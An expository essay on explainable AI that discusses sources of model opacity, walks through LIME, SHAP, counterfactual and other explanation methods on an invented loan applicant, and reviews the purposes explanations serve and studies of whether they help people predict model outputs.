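# Explaining black-box AI: the problem and the purposes explanations serve

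## What makes a machine-learning model a black box?

In machine learning, a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose steps between them that person cannot follow. Machine learning is a way of programming computers by example. To build a system that screens loan applications, engineers take a record of past loans and run a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose formula until its outputs fit the record, rather than writing the rules for a good risk themselves. Models of this kind read X-rays, flag fraud and write text, often more accurately than any handwritten rules, but they come without an explanation of why a given input led to a given output.

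People want explanations of a model so that they can predict its behavior, find its faults, assign blame, justify a decision or understand it, and a research field called explainable AI (XAI) tries to supply them. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace this interest to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if one counts expert systems, which were programs that applied hand-written rules. Expert systems were comparatively easy to explain, because the rule that produced an answer also served as the explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, reproduce an example in which a program recommends a tax cut because its rule for tax cuts requires high inflation and a trade deficit, and the country has both. Machine-learning models don't come with this kind of explanation, because nobody writes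 their rules by hand.

### How training sets the numbers

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, which engineers call parameters. Take an invented lender whose model uses three facts about each applicant, all recorded as 0 or 1: *I* for a high income, *D* for low debt, and *P* for a postcode the lender favours. The model computes

$$\text{Score} = 0.1 + 0.3I + 0.2D + 0.2ID + 0.1P$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores 0.5 or more. The term 0.2*ID* adds something only when income is high and debt is low at the same time.

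The developers chose the shape of this formula, but training set the 0.3 and the 0.2. Training starts from arbitrary values, runs the formula on a past applicant, and compares the score with what happened (1 if the applicant repaid, 0 if not). It then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this over thousands of applicants, many times, until the error stops falling. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) makes the general point that developers pick the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, while training determines the parameter values. He counts this as an advantage as well as a drawback, since training can reach subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

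Most modern models are neural networks, which are made of many small connected units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result on. A modest network for the same lender, with twenty inputs, two layers of a hundred units and a single output, has 12,301 parameters. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have many billions.

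A developer can print every one of these numbers and still not understand the model, partly because the list is so long and partly because a parameter means little on its own. Even in the lender's five-number formula, a high income adds 0.3 for someone with high debt and 0.5 for someone with low debt. In a network, the effect of one parameter depends on thousands of others, and the bends mean that it may matter a great deal for one applicant and not at all for the next. A number's place in the list also carries no meaning. Shuffling the hundred units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the printout but leaves every output the same.

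Zednik adds that networks often form internal representations of abstract properties that do not correspond to individual parameters. To understand why a network classified a picture as a bird, it is more useful to know that a pattern of activity inside it represents wings than to know the value of any one connection. A printout of the parameters contains information about what the pattern represents only implicitly.

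With three yes-or-no inputs, it is easy to tabulate the model's output for all eight possible applicants, but with thirty, the table would have more than a billion rows.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

A model's size is only one reason someone may be unable to follow it. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the scale and character of machine learning itself.

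Any model, even the five-number formula, can be a black box if the lender keeps it secret. Wachter and colleagues list the usual motives for secrecy: protecting trade secrets, protecting the privacy of the people in the data, and stopping applicants from gaming the system. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases where the institution could find out the reasons for a decision but does not pass them on. A court or regulator can remove this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure.

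Disclosure helps much less when a person cannot read code. If the lender published its model as a program, most applicants would understand little more than before, though a friend who reads code could help them. Burrell's third source of opacity remains even when the reader has the program and can read it. She attributes it to the mismatch between training, which optimises over a great many dimensions at once, and human reasoning, which uses a handful of considerations that people can put into words.

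Researchers disagree about how deep the opacity of machine-learning models goes. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that people cannot understand in practice from systems that nobody could understand in principle, and they put virtually every model trained on large datasets, including language models, in both classes. Their practical case is strong, since a model has too many connections for anyone to inspect and developers may replace it within weeks or months, before anyone could finish a full review. Their case for opacity in principle is weaker because it rests partly on the claim that the relevant mathematics may not yet be known, and that mathematics could be discovered later. Zednik similarly observes that better analytic techniques reduce what is practically impossible to know.

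Distinguishing the sources of opacity matters for policy because each needs a different remedy. A disclosure law does not reduce the opacity that comes from a model's scale. Even a clever explanation method does not help a loan applicant if the lender will not run it or release the result.

### Opaque to whom, and about what?

All three sources concern a particular person, and philosophers have built this into the definition of opacity. Most later discussions start from Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), which is about scientific simulations rather than machine learning. On his account, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time when that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque when the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature he or she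 is.

The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is vague, and Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, try to pin it down. They treat the process as an argument for its own result and the elements as the steps of that argument. Opacity then means that a person lacks access to the steps and cannot survey them, that is, check them all in the time available. Their example of a process that passes the test is a program, written in machine code, that prints "hello world". A programmer who understands the processor's circuits can justify every step of it. Almost nothing of practical interest is that short. (They go on to argue that a reliable process can deserve belief even if no one has surveyed it.)

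Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds both definitions too narrow. If a climate simulation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist may well know the outcome of each, so the simulation would hardly count as opaque. But it is doubtful that every step is relevant if the steps are single additions. Letting a person's interests determine which steps are relevant does not help, since a process would then stop being opaque to anybody who did not care about it. Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

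Beisbart's definition seems the better one for machine learning. A clerk could work through every multiplication in the lender's 12,301-parameter network for one applicant and find no mistake. The clerk would have surveyed the whole process but still could not tell the applicant why the score was low. However, Beisbart measures difficulty for people in general, so the definition doesn't account for the particular person an explanation is usually meant to help.

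Zednik also treats opacity as relative to a person, but adds that it depends on what that person is trying to find out. The question "is this model a black box?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies both. His example is also a loan-risk system. The bank teller who types in the application needs to know what goes in each field and which output to pass along, and for that job the system is not opaque at all. The engineer who maintains it needs to know which internal variables to change when it goes wrong. An examiner needs to know whether it complies with anti-discrimination law, which even an engineer who knows every parameter might be unable to tell.

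### Explanation methods, tried on one applicant

An explanation method produces an account of a model or of one of its outputs. The main kinds work quite differently, which is easiest to see on a model simple enough to check by hand. For example, Ben has a low income, high debt and an unfavoured postcode, each entered as 0 in a lender's model. The model scores him 0.1, and the lender turns him down.

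*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. One well-known version is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It never looks inside the model. It makes many altered copies of the case in question, runs the model on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Formally, it picks the explanation *g* that minimises

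$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the model *f* on cases near *x* (with π measuring nearness), and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. Ribeiro and colleagues include the second term because a list of several hundred weights would be no explanation to most readers, however accurate.

If we change one of Ben's inputs at a time, the model gives 0.4 with a high income, 0.3 with low debt and 0.2 with a favoured postcode. A weighted sum fitted only to Ben and these three neighbours would therefore be 0.1 + 0.3*I* + 0.2*D* + 0.1*P*. It matches the model exactly in those four cases. For someone in Ben's postcode with both a high income and low debt, it gives 0.6 while the model gives 0.8, because a weighted sum cannot include the joint term. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only local accuracy, and they concede that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model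 is highly non-linear even close to the case.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. The simplest variant compares the case with a single reference. Suppose the reference is an applicant whose income, debt and postcode values are all 1, and who scores 0.9. Ben scores 0.8 lower, and SHAP divides this difference among the three features.

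One way to measure each input's effect on the score is to start from the reference applicant and switch the inputs to Ben's values one at a time. If income goes first, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.4. Debt then takes it to 0.2, and postcode to 0.1. If debt goes first, the score drops from 0.9 to 0.5, and income then takes it to 0.2. Income lowers the score by 0.5 in the first order but only 0.3 in the second, because whichever of the two changes first also removes the joint bonus of 0.2. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging each input's effect over every possible order.

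| Order of the changes | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, postcode | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| income, postcode, debt | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| debt, income, postcode | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| debt, postcode, income | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| postcode, income, debt | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| postcode, debt, income | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | **−0.4** | **−0.3** | **−0.1** |

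The three averages add up to −0.8, as they should. With more inputs nobody writes out the orders. The general formula for the value of input *i*, out of a set *F* of inputs, groups together all the orders in which the same subset *S* has already changed:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have Ben's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The number of subsets doubles with every added input, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the sum instead of computing it exactly.

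Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a fixed definition of an absent input, only the Shapley values meet three conditions together: the attributions sum to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input whose effect grows never loses credit. This is a mathematical advantage, but it leaves open what "absent" should mean. Their own definition averages over the values that a missing input might take, given the inputs already present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the variant in Ben's table the "single-reference value" and stress that any such result holds only relative to its reference. If the reference applicant instead has a high income, high debt and a favoured postcode, and just gets the loan with 0.5, Ben's values become −0.3 for income, 0 for debt and −0.1 for postcode. Neither Ben nor the model has changed, but his debt has dropped out of the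 explanation because the new reference applicant also has high debt.

Choices like this one help explain why attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between the methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

Against the original reference, income has the largest Shapley value, −0.4, but a high income alone would not get Ben the loan. It would raise his score from 0.1 to 0.4, below the approval mark of 0.5. Ben might reasonably expect it to add the full 0.4 and bring him to 0.5, but the −0.4 is an average. Half of the orders behind it change income while debt is still low, where income is worth 0.5, and the other half change it while debt is high, as Ben's is, where income is worth 0.3. The Shapley value is calculated correctly, but it divides up the difference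 in score between Ben and the reference applicant. It does not measure the effect of changing only his income, and the calculation does not use the approval mark.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what change to the input would have changed the output, which for Ben means reaching the approval mark. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got one with £45,000. One can find such changes by trying altered inputs, without looking inside the model. No single change would get Ben approved, since the best score he could reach that way is 0.4. High income would be enough if combined with either low debt (0.8) or a favoured postcode (exactly 0.5), but low debt with a favoured postcode would reach only 0.4. Wachter and colleagues expect cases with several counterfactuals and often prefer to offer more than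 one, since the person may not be able to make the smallest change. Someone might be able to pay off debts but not move house, for example.

Counterfactuals and attributions describe the model, not the world around it. Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual holds every other variable constant. In reality, a higher salary might also help Ben clear his debts, but the model has no information about that effect.

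One can also explain a whole model by replacing it with a *simpler stand-in model* that people can read. Lundberg and Lee regard every explanation as such a model, an interpretable approximation of the original, and LIME's weighted sum stands in for the model near one case. The rule "approve anyone with a high income" agrees with the lender's model on seven of the eight possible applicants, all but Ben after his pay rise. A longer rule, "approve anyone with a high income who also has low debt or a favoured postcode", matches all eight decisions. But it doesn't show that low debt would lift Ben's score well above the approval threshold, while a favoured postcode would only just lift it that far.

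Unlike these methods, which treat the model as sealed, *readings of internal activations* examine what happens inside it. An activation is the number that a unit inside a network produces for a particular input. Researchers look for units whose activations rise when, say, a tree appears in a picture, or they train a second, small model to recover some property from the activations (Zednik discusses these techniques as feature-detector identification and diagnostic classification). The lender's formula has no inner units to read, but in its larger network researchers might find a pattern that tracks whether an applicant recently lost a job, even though no input field records this. Finding the pattern would show that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the score changes.

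Users can also ask a language model to explain its own answer, which produces a *self-explanation*. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Language-model explanations offer a different kind of evidence from attributions, stand-ins and counterfactuals, though *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) places all four in one framework. LIME, for example, runs the model on altered inputs and records the outputs. A self-explanation involves no such test. It is more text from the same parameters that produced the answer, and training a model to write convincing text does not by itself make that text match the computation. A chain of thought is somewhat better evidence of the computation, because the model takes its earlier words as input to its later ones, but the answer may still depend on something the written reasoning leaves out.

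### Faithful and plausible

Two standards apply to all of these methods, and an explanation can meet one without meeting the other. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful. For a large network, that description would be unreadable, so every usable explanation leaves something out. Sokol and Flach warn that methods which work on any model from the outside are prone to low fidelity, and that their parts must be fitted to the particular case to give a faithful result.

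A reader's satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that it is faithful to the model, because a reader who could check it would seldom have needed it. Suppose Ben gets his pay rise, applies again and scores 0.4. The lender refuses him again and writes that his debts are too high. The letter is convincing and correct as far as it goes, since low debt would have raised his score to 0.8. But with the same income and debts in a favoured postcode, he would have scored 0.5 and got the loan. The letter does not mention the postcode, and nothing in it would lead Ben to ask about it.

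## What are explanations for?

Whether the lender's letter to Ben is a good explanation depends on what he wants it for. It is useful if he wants a loan next year, because it points to his debts, which he can pay off, but useless if he wants to find out whether the lender favours some neighbourhoods over others, because it leaves out his postcode. Miller (2017) complained in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition of what makes a good explanation.

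In a 2006 review, *Explanation and Understanding*, the psychologist Frank Keil distinguished five purposes of explanation: prediction, diagnosis, blame, justification or rationalisation, and aesthetic pleasure. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, count his review among the key articles on the psychology of explanation. They were writing for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency.

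### Keil's five purposes

All five purposes can come up over a single loan application. An applicant who knows why the lender refused a neighbour can *predict* his own chances. A developer wants to *diagnose* why the model turned away a customer who would have repaid. A family that lost a house because of a wrong refusal wants to know whom to *blame*. The lender's manager has to *justify* the refusal to a regulator. And somebody with no stake may enjoy seeing how the model works, which Keil calls *aesthetic pleasure*.

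Keil groups justification and rationalisation together. In both, someone defends an action by giving reasons, but a person who rationalises acted for other reasons. The two need different tests of success, because a rationalisation succeeds as soon as the audience accepts it.

| Purpose | Question | Who typically asks | Looks | Succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What will the model do with the next case? | Doctors, drivers and others who rely on the model | Forward | People forecast new outputs better with the explanation than without it |
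| Diagnosis | What went wrong, and where? | Developers, accident investigators | Back to the fault, then forward to the repair | Repairing what the explanation points to stops the error |
| Blame | Who should answer for this harm? | Injured people, courts, insurers | Back | It connects the harm to someone who should have acted differently and could have |
| Justification | Was the decision right, or at least permissible? | People affected, regulators | Back to a decision, or forward to a policy | The reasons are true and meet the relevant standard |
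| Aesthetic pleasure | How does this fit together? | Anyone curious | Neither | The person finds it satisfying |

Prediction is the easiest of these to measure. An experimenter gives people an explanation, shows them new cases and counts how often they correctly guess the model's output, which researchers call simulatability. Suppose a reader concludes from Ben's letter that applicants with low debt get the loan and applicants with high debt do not. That rule is right about five of the eight possible applicants, the same number that someone who had never seen the letter would get right by guessing "refused" every time.

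The test for a diagnosis is just as firm but slower, because the developer has to change the suspect part and see whether the errors stop.

Blaming or justifying a model requires a standard to judge it by, which no description of the model contains. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that explanation methods describe how an output came about but do not supply good reasons for it. If a model gives great weight to postcodes, it does so because they helped it fit the training data, but this does not settle whether the people who built it should have let it use them. Mueller and colleagues report a similar observation by the computer scientist Ed Felten, that we may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how it is consistent with a legal or moral code.

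*Justifiability and AI* gives the example of a child who throws a rock at a window and, when a parent demands an explanation, begins with how he moved his left arm to pick up the rock. The parent would stop him, because the question was why he thought throwing it was acceptable. His answer is accurate, but more detail about the arm would not improve it.

### Explaining without predicting

One could argue that every explanation serves prediction, which would shorten Keil's list. A famous philosophical theory published by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948 lends some support to this idea. They held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, a pond froze because water freezes below 0 °C and the air stayed at −5 °C all night. Anyone who had known both facts the day before could have predicted the ice, so the explanation looks like a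 prediction made after the event.

Keil and Wilson (2000), in *Explanation and Cognition*, doubt that people seek explanations only to make predictions. Few of us would try to predict next year's fashions, but we happily explain this year's once they have arrived. Someone new to cricket may ask an enthusiast about the finer points to follow the game, without wanting to forecast the result. At a funeral, relatives try to make sense of the contradictory sides of the person who has died because they want a coherent picture that they can comfortably remember.

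Some of these examples are stronger than others. A sceptic could say of the fashion case that an explanation nobody could have used in advance may just be a story made to fit. Following a cricket match surely involves some expectation of what the bowler will do next, and Keil and Wilson say that the newcomer will gather more from the next match. The funeral example is harder to dismiss, since the relatives have nothing left to predict about the dead person.

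Prediction is also possible without much explanation. According to Keil and Wilson, three-year-olds reliably predict how objects and people will behave, but even five-year-olds, when asked how something works, usually say "because" and then restate what it does. They add that children may understand more than they can put into words, as adults do when they follow an explanation but can't repeat it. A black-box model is a more extreme case, since it can predict loan defaults very well without providing any explanation for them.

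Keil and Wilson conclude that people have several motives for explaining. They expect the set of purposes to be small and the purposes to depend on one another, so an explanation that helps someone look for new information may also help with prediction. The same goes for explanations of models. A developer who has diagnosed a fault can usually predict which other cases it will affect, and a court assigning blame will often need the diagnosis first.

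### One event, many true explanations

If explanations serve several purposes, the best explanation of an event should change with the purpose even when the facts stay the same. The philosopher N. R. Hanson's classic example, from 1958, is a road death. A physician might give the cause as "multiple haemorrhage", a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake block, and a civic planner as "the presence of tall shrubbery at that turning".

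All four explanations can be right, and each would be false if the facts were different, so Hanson's point does not mean we can believe whatever suits us. The four professionals choose different parts of the same causal history because they do different things with it. The carriage-builder can redesign a brake, and the planner can have the shrubs cut back. Only the barrister assigns blame, by applying a standard of careful driving that the physician does not need.

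*Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (Leake, 1991) quotes Hanson and adds a simpler case. A company with bad management and excessive local taxes goes bankrupt, and either problem alone would have been enough to ruin it. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can use the explanation about taxes, because she can lower them, but not the one about management, because the government does not run the company. A shareholder whose money is in a low-tax state prefers the explanation about management, because bad managers are the danger he has to look out for.

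Leake argues that we can't give both of them every cause, because the list would never end. The bankruptcy also depended on rival products, consumer demand, labour relations, cash reserves and the bankruptcy laws. All of these are true causes, so a useful explanation has to select a few of them using some criterion besides truth.

An explanation also depends on what someone compares the event with. Leake credits this idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie and illustrates it with a car that crashes while going round a bend. Someone comparing the bend with other bends may say it crashed because this one is sharp, while someone comparing the trip with the same car's earlier trips round the bend may say it crashed because the driver was sleepy. Shapley values depend on a comparison in the same way, which is why Ben's explanation no longer included his debt when the reference applicant also had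 high debt.

Leake built these ideas into ACCEPTER, a program that judged explanations of surprising events in news stories. Programs of the time mostly used fixed criteria, such as a short chain of causes, to choose the explanation most likely to be valid. ACCEPTER also considered how the explainer intended to use the explanation. It started from an *anomaly*, an event that conflicts with the explainer's beliefs or expectations. An anomaly affects some of the explainer's goals, the explainer needs plans to deal with those effects, and each plan requires particular information to succeed. Leake calls the need to get that information from an explanation an *explanation purpose*. For each purpose, ACCEPTER applied a particular combination of checks, drawn from a small shared set, to the causes an explanation proposed. The explainer can then reject an explanation that fails the checks, or elaborate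 it until it supplies the missing information.

In the bankruptcy example, the politician's goal would be to prevent a repetition and her plan would be to change something the government controls, so she would need a cause within its control. "High taxes" passes that check and "bad management" fails. The shareholder plans to sell his stake in any company heading the same way, so he would need a cause that could also be at work in a low-tax state. For him, "bad management" passes and "high taxes" fails, although the known facts about the bankruptcy are the same.

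More recent philosophy has generalised the idea. *Explanatory pragmatism*, which deals with medical AI, treats explaining as an act of communication and judges an explanation by whether it would help an attentive audience reach the relevant understanding. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) is more formal and represents listeners by what they already know and the decisions they face. Mueller and colleagues also cite experimental support from Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, who found that learners' goals affected which explanations they considered good.

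If we judge explanations by how well they serve a goal, a false explanation can count as a good one. Leake illustrates this with a scene from the film *Breaking Away*, in which a used-car salesman is on a test drive when the car dies and will not restart. He tells the buyer that he must have put expensive petrol in it by mistake, and that the car hates expensive petrol. This false explanation serves the salesman's goal because it excuses the car and makes it sound cheap to run. For the buyer, who wants to know whether the car is any good, it is worse than no explanation. We therefore have to specify whose goal an explanation should serve, and for every purpose on Keil's list except rationalisation (and perhaps pleasure), the explanation also has to be true.

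### A car, a wall and three people asking why

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, apply the same reasoning to AI. In their example, a self-driving car runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs, so as to improve the system. The passenger may need to know that the car hit the wall to save a life. A court wants to know who is responsible for the damage, and looks for the rules behind the decision. In Keil's terms, these three purposes are diagnosis, justification and blame.

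Gilpin and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they say that an explanation suited to one of these roles is useless to people in the others. The explanation that comforts the passenger is true only if the system really detected a pedestrian. If it mistook a shadow for one, the developer's records are the way to find out. A court deciding whether the manufacturer was careless would want the same records, but it would also need facts they do not contain, such as what testing the manufacturer did and who approved the car for the road.

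A person's role doesn't determine what they want from an explanation either. McDermid and colleagues note that one user may have several purposes, such as checking that a model complies with regulations and deciding whether to rely on a particular output, and that people in very different roles may share a purpose. The passenger who was content to hear about the pedestrian may want to assign blame after receiving the repair bill.

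### Recourse, contesting a decision, and trust

*Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, a psychology paper, mentions prediction and control, fixing something broken, finding underlying causes, interpreting data and satisfaction as purposes of explanation. These overlap a good deal with Keil's list but omit blame and justification, which arise between people and matter a great deal when a machine refuses someone a loan.

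Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, start from the person affected by a decision and distinguish three purposes of explanations. *Justification*, in their sense, concerns whether using a model at all is defensible, for everyone it might be applied to. *Recourse* helps a person get a different decision in future. *Contestability* means giving people enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked.

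Recourse is mostly an application of prediction. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got her an interview can predict what the model will do with a changed application. But for recourse, she must also be able to get an internship, and the employer must still be using the same model when she reapplies.

Contesting a decision requires both diagnosis and justification, since the person has to find something wrong with the decision and show that it matters. An explanation can give someone recourse without helping them do this. Suppose that Ben, after his pay rise, lives in a favoured postcode but a clerk entered it wrongly. His correct score is 0.5, and he should have had the loan. The letter about his debts still gives him good recourse, because clearing them would get him approved even with the wrong postcode on file. But he might spend two years paying them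 off without discovering the error that had denied him the loan.

Huang and Grote's justification is broader than Keil's in one way and narrower in another. Its epistemic side mainly concerns whether the model is reliable, and its moral side includes fairness and legitimacy. Specialists establish reliability from the model's overall track record, and the developers and the institution are responsible for showing it. A person who contests a decision, by contrast, must find the error. This distinction is useful, but a model with an excellent record still gets some people wrong, and a person it has refused may reasonably want the reasons. Huang and Grote acknowledge that another philosopher, Dishaw, holds the opposing view that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision. Keil's heading covers both kinds of justification, and an explanation should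 make clear which it offers.

They do not claim that their three purposes are exhaustive, and the developer's search for bugs falls outside them. Recourse and contestability each combine purposes already on Keil's list with something the person can do about the result, so they do not show that he missed a basic purpose. Distinguishing the two is still useful in practice, because an explanation can support one without supporting the other, as Ben's wrongly entered postcode shows.

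Explanations can also serve to build trust, which is often the explainer's aim and not the listener's. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* examines apps that ask about a person's symptoms and advise where to seek care. The apps' explanations are meant to make people trust the advice enough to follow it, and so relieve the health system. Users want to know what is causing their symptoms, and an explanation could gain their trust without telling them that.

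Gilpin and colleagues describe systems that win trust without being trustworthy as a new "dark pattern", the designers' term for an interface that tricks its users. They also mention a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people were satisfied with empty information as long as it had the grammatical form of an explanation. If trust alone counted as success, empty explanations could qualify. A better test is whether people come to rely on a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. This again requires prediction, because people must be able to tell when the model is likely to fail.

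### Generalising as the common function

Teachers use explanations to help people learn, a purpose that Keil's list also seems to leave out. In *The structure and function of explanations*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2006) gives learning a much larger role, arguing that explanations guide people in generalising from cases they know to cases they don't. On this view, explanations serve various purposes, but this one function underlies them.

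Her argument begins with how explanations are built. Someone who explains a forest fire by lightning names a cause and also places the fire under the general pattern that lightning can start fires in certain conditions. The pattern separates relevant details, such as the lightning, from irrelevant ones, such as the fact that it struck at 22.04 on a Tuesday. The person then knows which details to look for next time.

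Several experiments support her. In one by Bob Rehder, people learned about an invented kind of ant and judged whether a property of one ant would also hold for another. Without an explanation, they relied on overall resemblance. When Rehder told them that a particular feature caused the property, they almost entirely ignored resemblance and extended the property to ants with that feature. What people already know about causes has the same effect. When people who know little about fish are told that herring and tuna have a disease, they expect it in wolffish more than in dolphins. Fishing experts can work out that tuna may catch the disease by eating infected herring, so they extend it to dolphins, which also eat herring.

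Explaining also seems to help people learn. Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman gave children, most of them three years old, 24 problems over 12 sessions. The children had to say, for example, where a bear would look for an object that somebody moved while the bear was asleep. Children who had to explain every correct answer did better afterwards than a comparison group who explained only half of them, and only the first group solved a new type of problem. Lombrozo attributes the difference to explaining, since both groups received the same amount of feedback. However, the comparison group did its problems in fewer sessions, so some of the difference may come from spreading the practice out.

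Lombrozo and Carey's version of the idea, which they call "Explanation for Export" in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (2006), is that explanations pick out information likely to be useful for later prediction and intervention. This also explains why people are interested in past events. Lombrozo says in Edge's *Learning By Thinking* that something about understanding what happened is crucial to predicting and intervening later.

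The theory fits much of Keil's list. A diagnosis is valuable largely because the same fault would otherwise recur. A justification also generalises in a sense, since a lender that gives high debt as its reason for refusing Ben commits itself to treating similar debts the same way. Blame fits less well, because a court that orders compensation for an accident needs to know who caused it even if nothing like it could happen again. The salesman with the dead car isn't trying to help anyone generalise correctly either.

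Lombrozo's theory may be right about why people explain things so readily, but it does not settle what a particular person wants when she asks for an explanation. Someone who asks why a model refused her may want compensation or an apology, and an explanation that improved her predictions would not give her either.

Lombrozo also warns that explanations based on false beliefs can perpetuate mistakes, and Rehder's result suggests how a partial explanation of a model could do the same. Once his participants knew of a cause, they largely stopped attending to resemblance. Someone who reads Ben's letter and focuses on debt in the same way will expect an applicant with a low income, no debts and an unfavoured postcode to get the loan. But the model scores that applicant 0.3, lower than Ben's score.

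## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Ben's letter would mislead anyone who used it to predict the lender's next decision, but it is only one invented example. To find out whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs in general, researchers measure simulatability with *simulation tests*. In these tests, people, or AI models standing in for them, predict the outputs with and without an explanation.

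The tests take two forms, which go back to a 2017 proposal by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In *forward simulation*, someone studies examples of what a model does and then predicts its output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees one input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. In a forward test of a lender's model, the person would predict the decision for a new applicant, while in a counterfactual test they might see that the model refused Ben and predict its decision if his postcode were different.

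### Predict, explain, predict again

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their tests to isolate the effect of explanations. In their forward test, people first studied 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's prediction, and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's outputs for the same new inputs again. The counterfactual test also had one round of predictions without explanations and one with them.

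Several precautions kept the scores from being inflated. People never had to predict the model's output on the explained examples, because a LIME explanation includes the model's estimated probability and so reveals the answer. The model was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so nobody could do well by solving the task themselves and assuming the model agreed. People also had to answer every item, since a method that covers only a few easy cases would otherwise look better than it is. The forward test still has a small weakness, because people saw the examples a second time along with the explanations, and the second look may help a little on its own.

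Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates with some background in computing or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With the two kinds of test combined, only LIME on the census records gave a definite gain. It raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points from an average of 71%, though the data were compatible with a gain of anywhere from 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, LIME added one point. A method that shows the most similar known example added 9.5 points in counterfactual tests but nothing in forward tests. These two clear gains came from a set of twenty overlapping estimates, about one of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no method helped. But the study was also small enough to miss real gains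 from the other methods.

In one example where the explanations failed, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. People had to predict its rating after an edit that, among other changes, replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". The correct answer was negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were right. One method, Anchor, had explained the original rating with a rule that the output would very probably stay positive as long as "bittersweet" was present, but that rule doesn't apply to a sentence without the word. Another method, LIME, had given tiny weights to the words that changed, so the edit seemed unlikely to affect the rating.

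Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly.

### Is the explanation at fault, or the reader?

An explanation can fail a simulation test because it lacks the information needed for the prediction, or because people cannot use the information it has. To tell these causes apart, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, trained small machine-learning programs to do the same prediction task as people, using the same explanations. If even a trained program cannot predict the answer, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

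Their programs reproduced Hase and Bansal's finding that LIME helped most on the census task, though each program saw an explanation of the input it had to predict, which Hase and Bansal had not allowed for people. A second task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature rose. With LIME explanations, the programs eventually got almost every answer right, but with SHAP they reached only 65%, against 60% with no explanation. People also did best with LIME, getting 69% right, against 41% with SHAP and 49% with no explanation. As with Ben's income, a Shapley value does not measure the effect of changing one feature on its own. SHAP, unlike LIME, did help with a different task, spotting errors in training data.

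The people given LIME still scored 30 points below the programs. Some learned to use the explanations and others did not.

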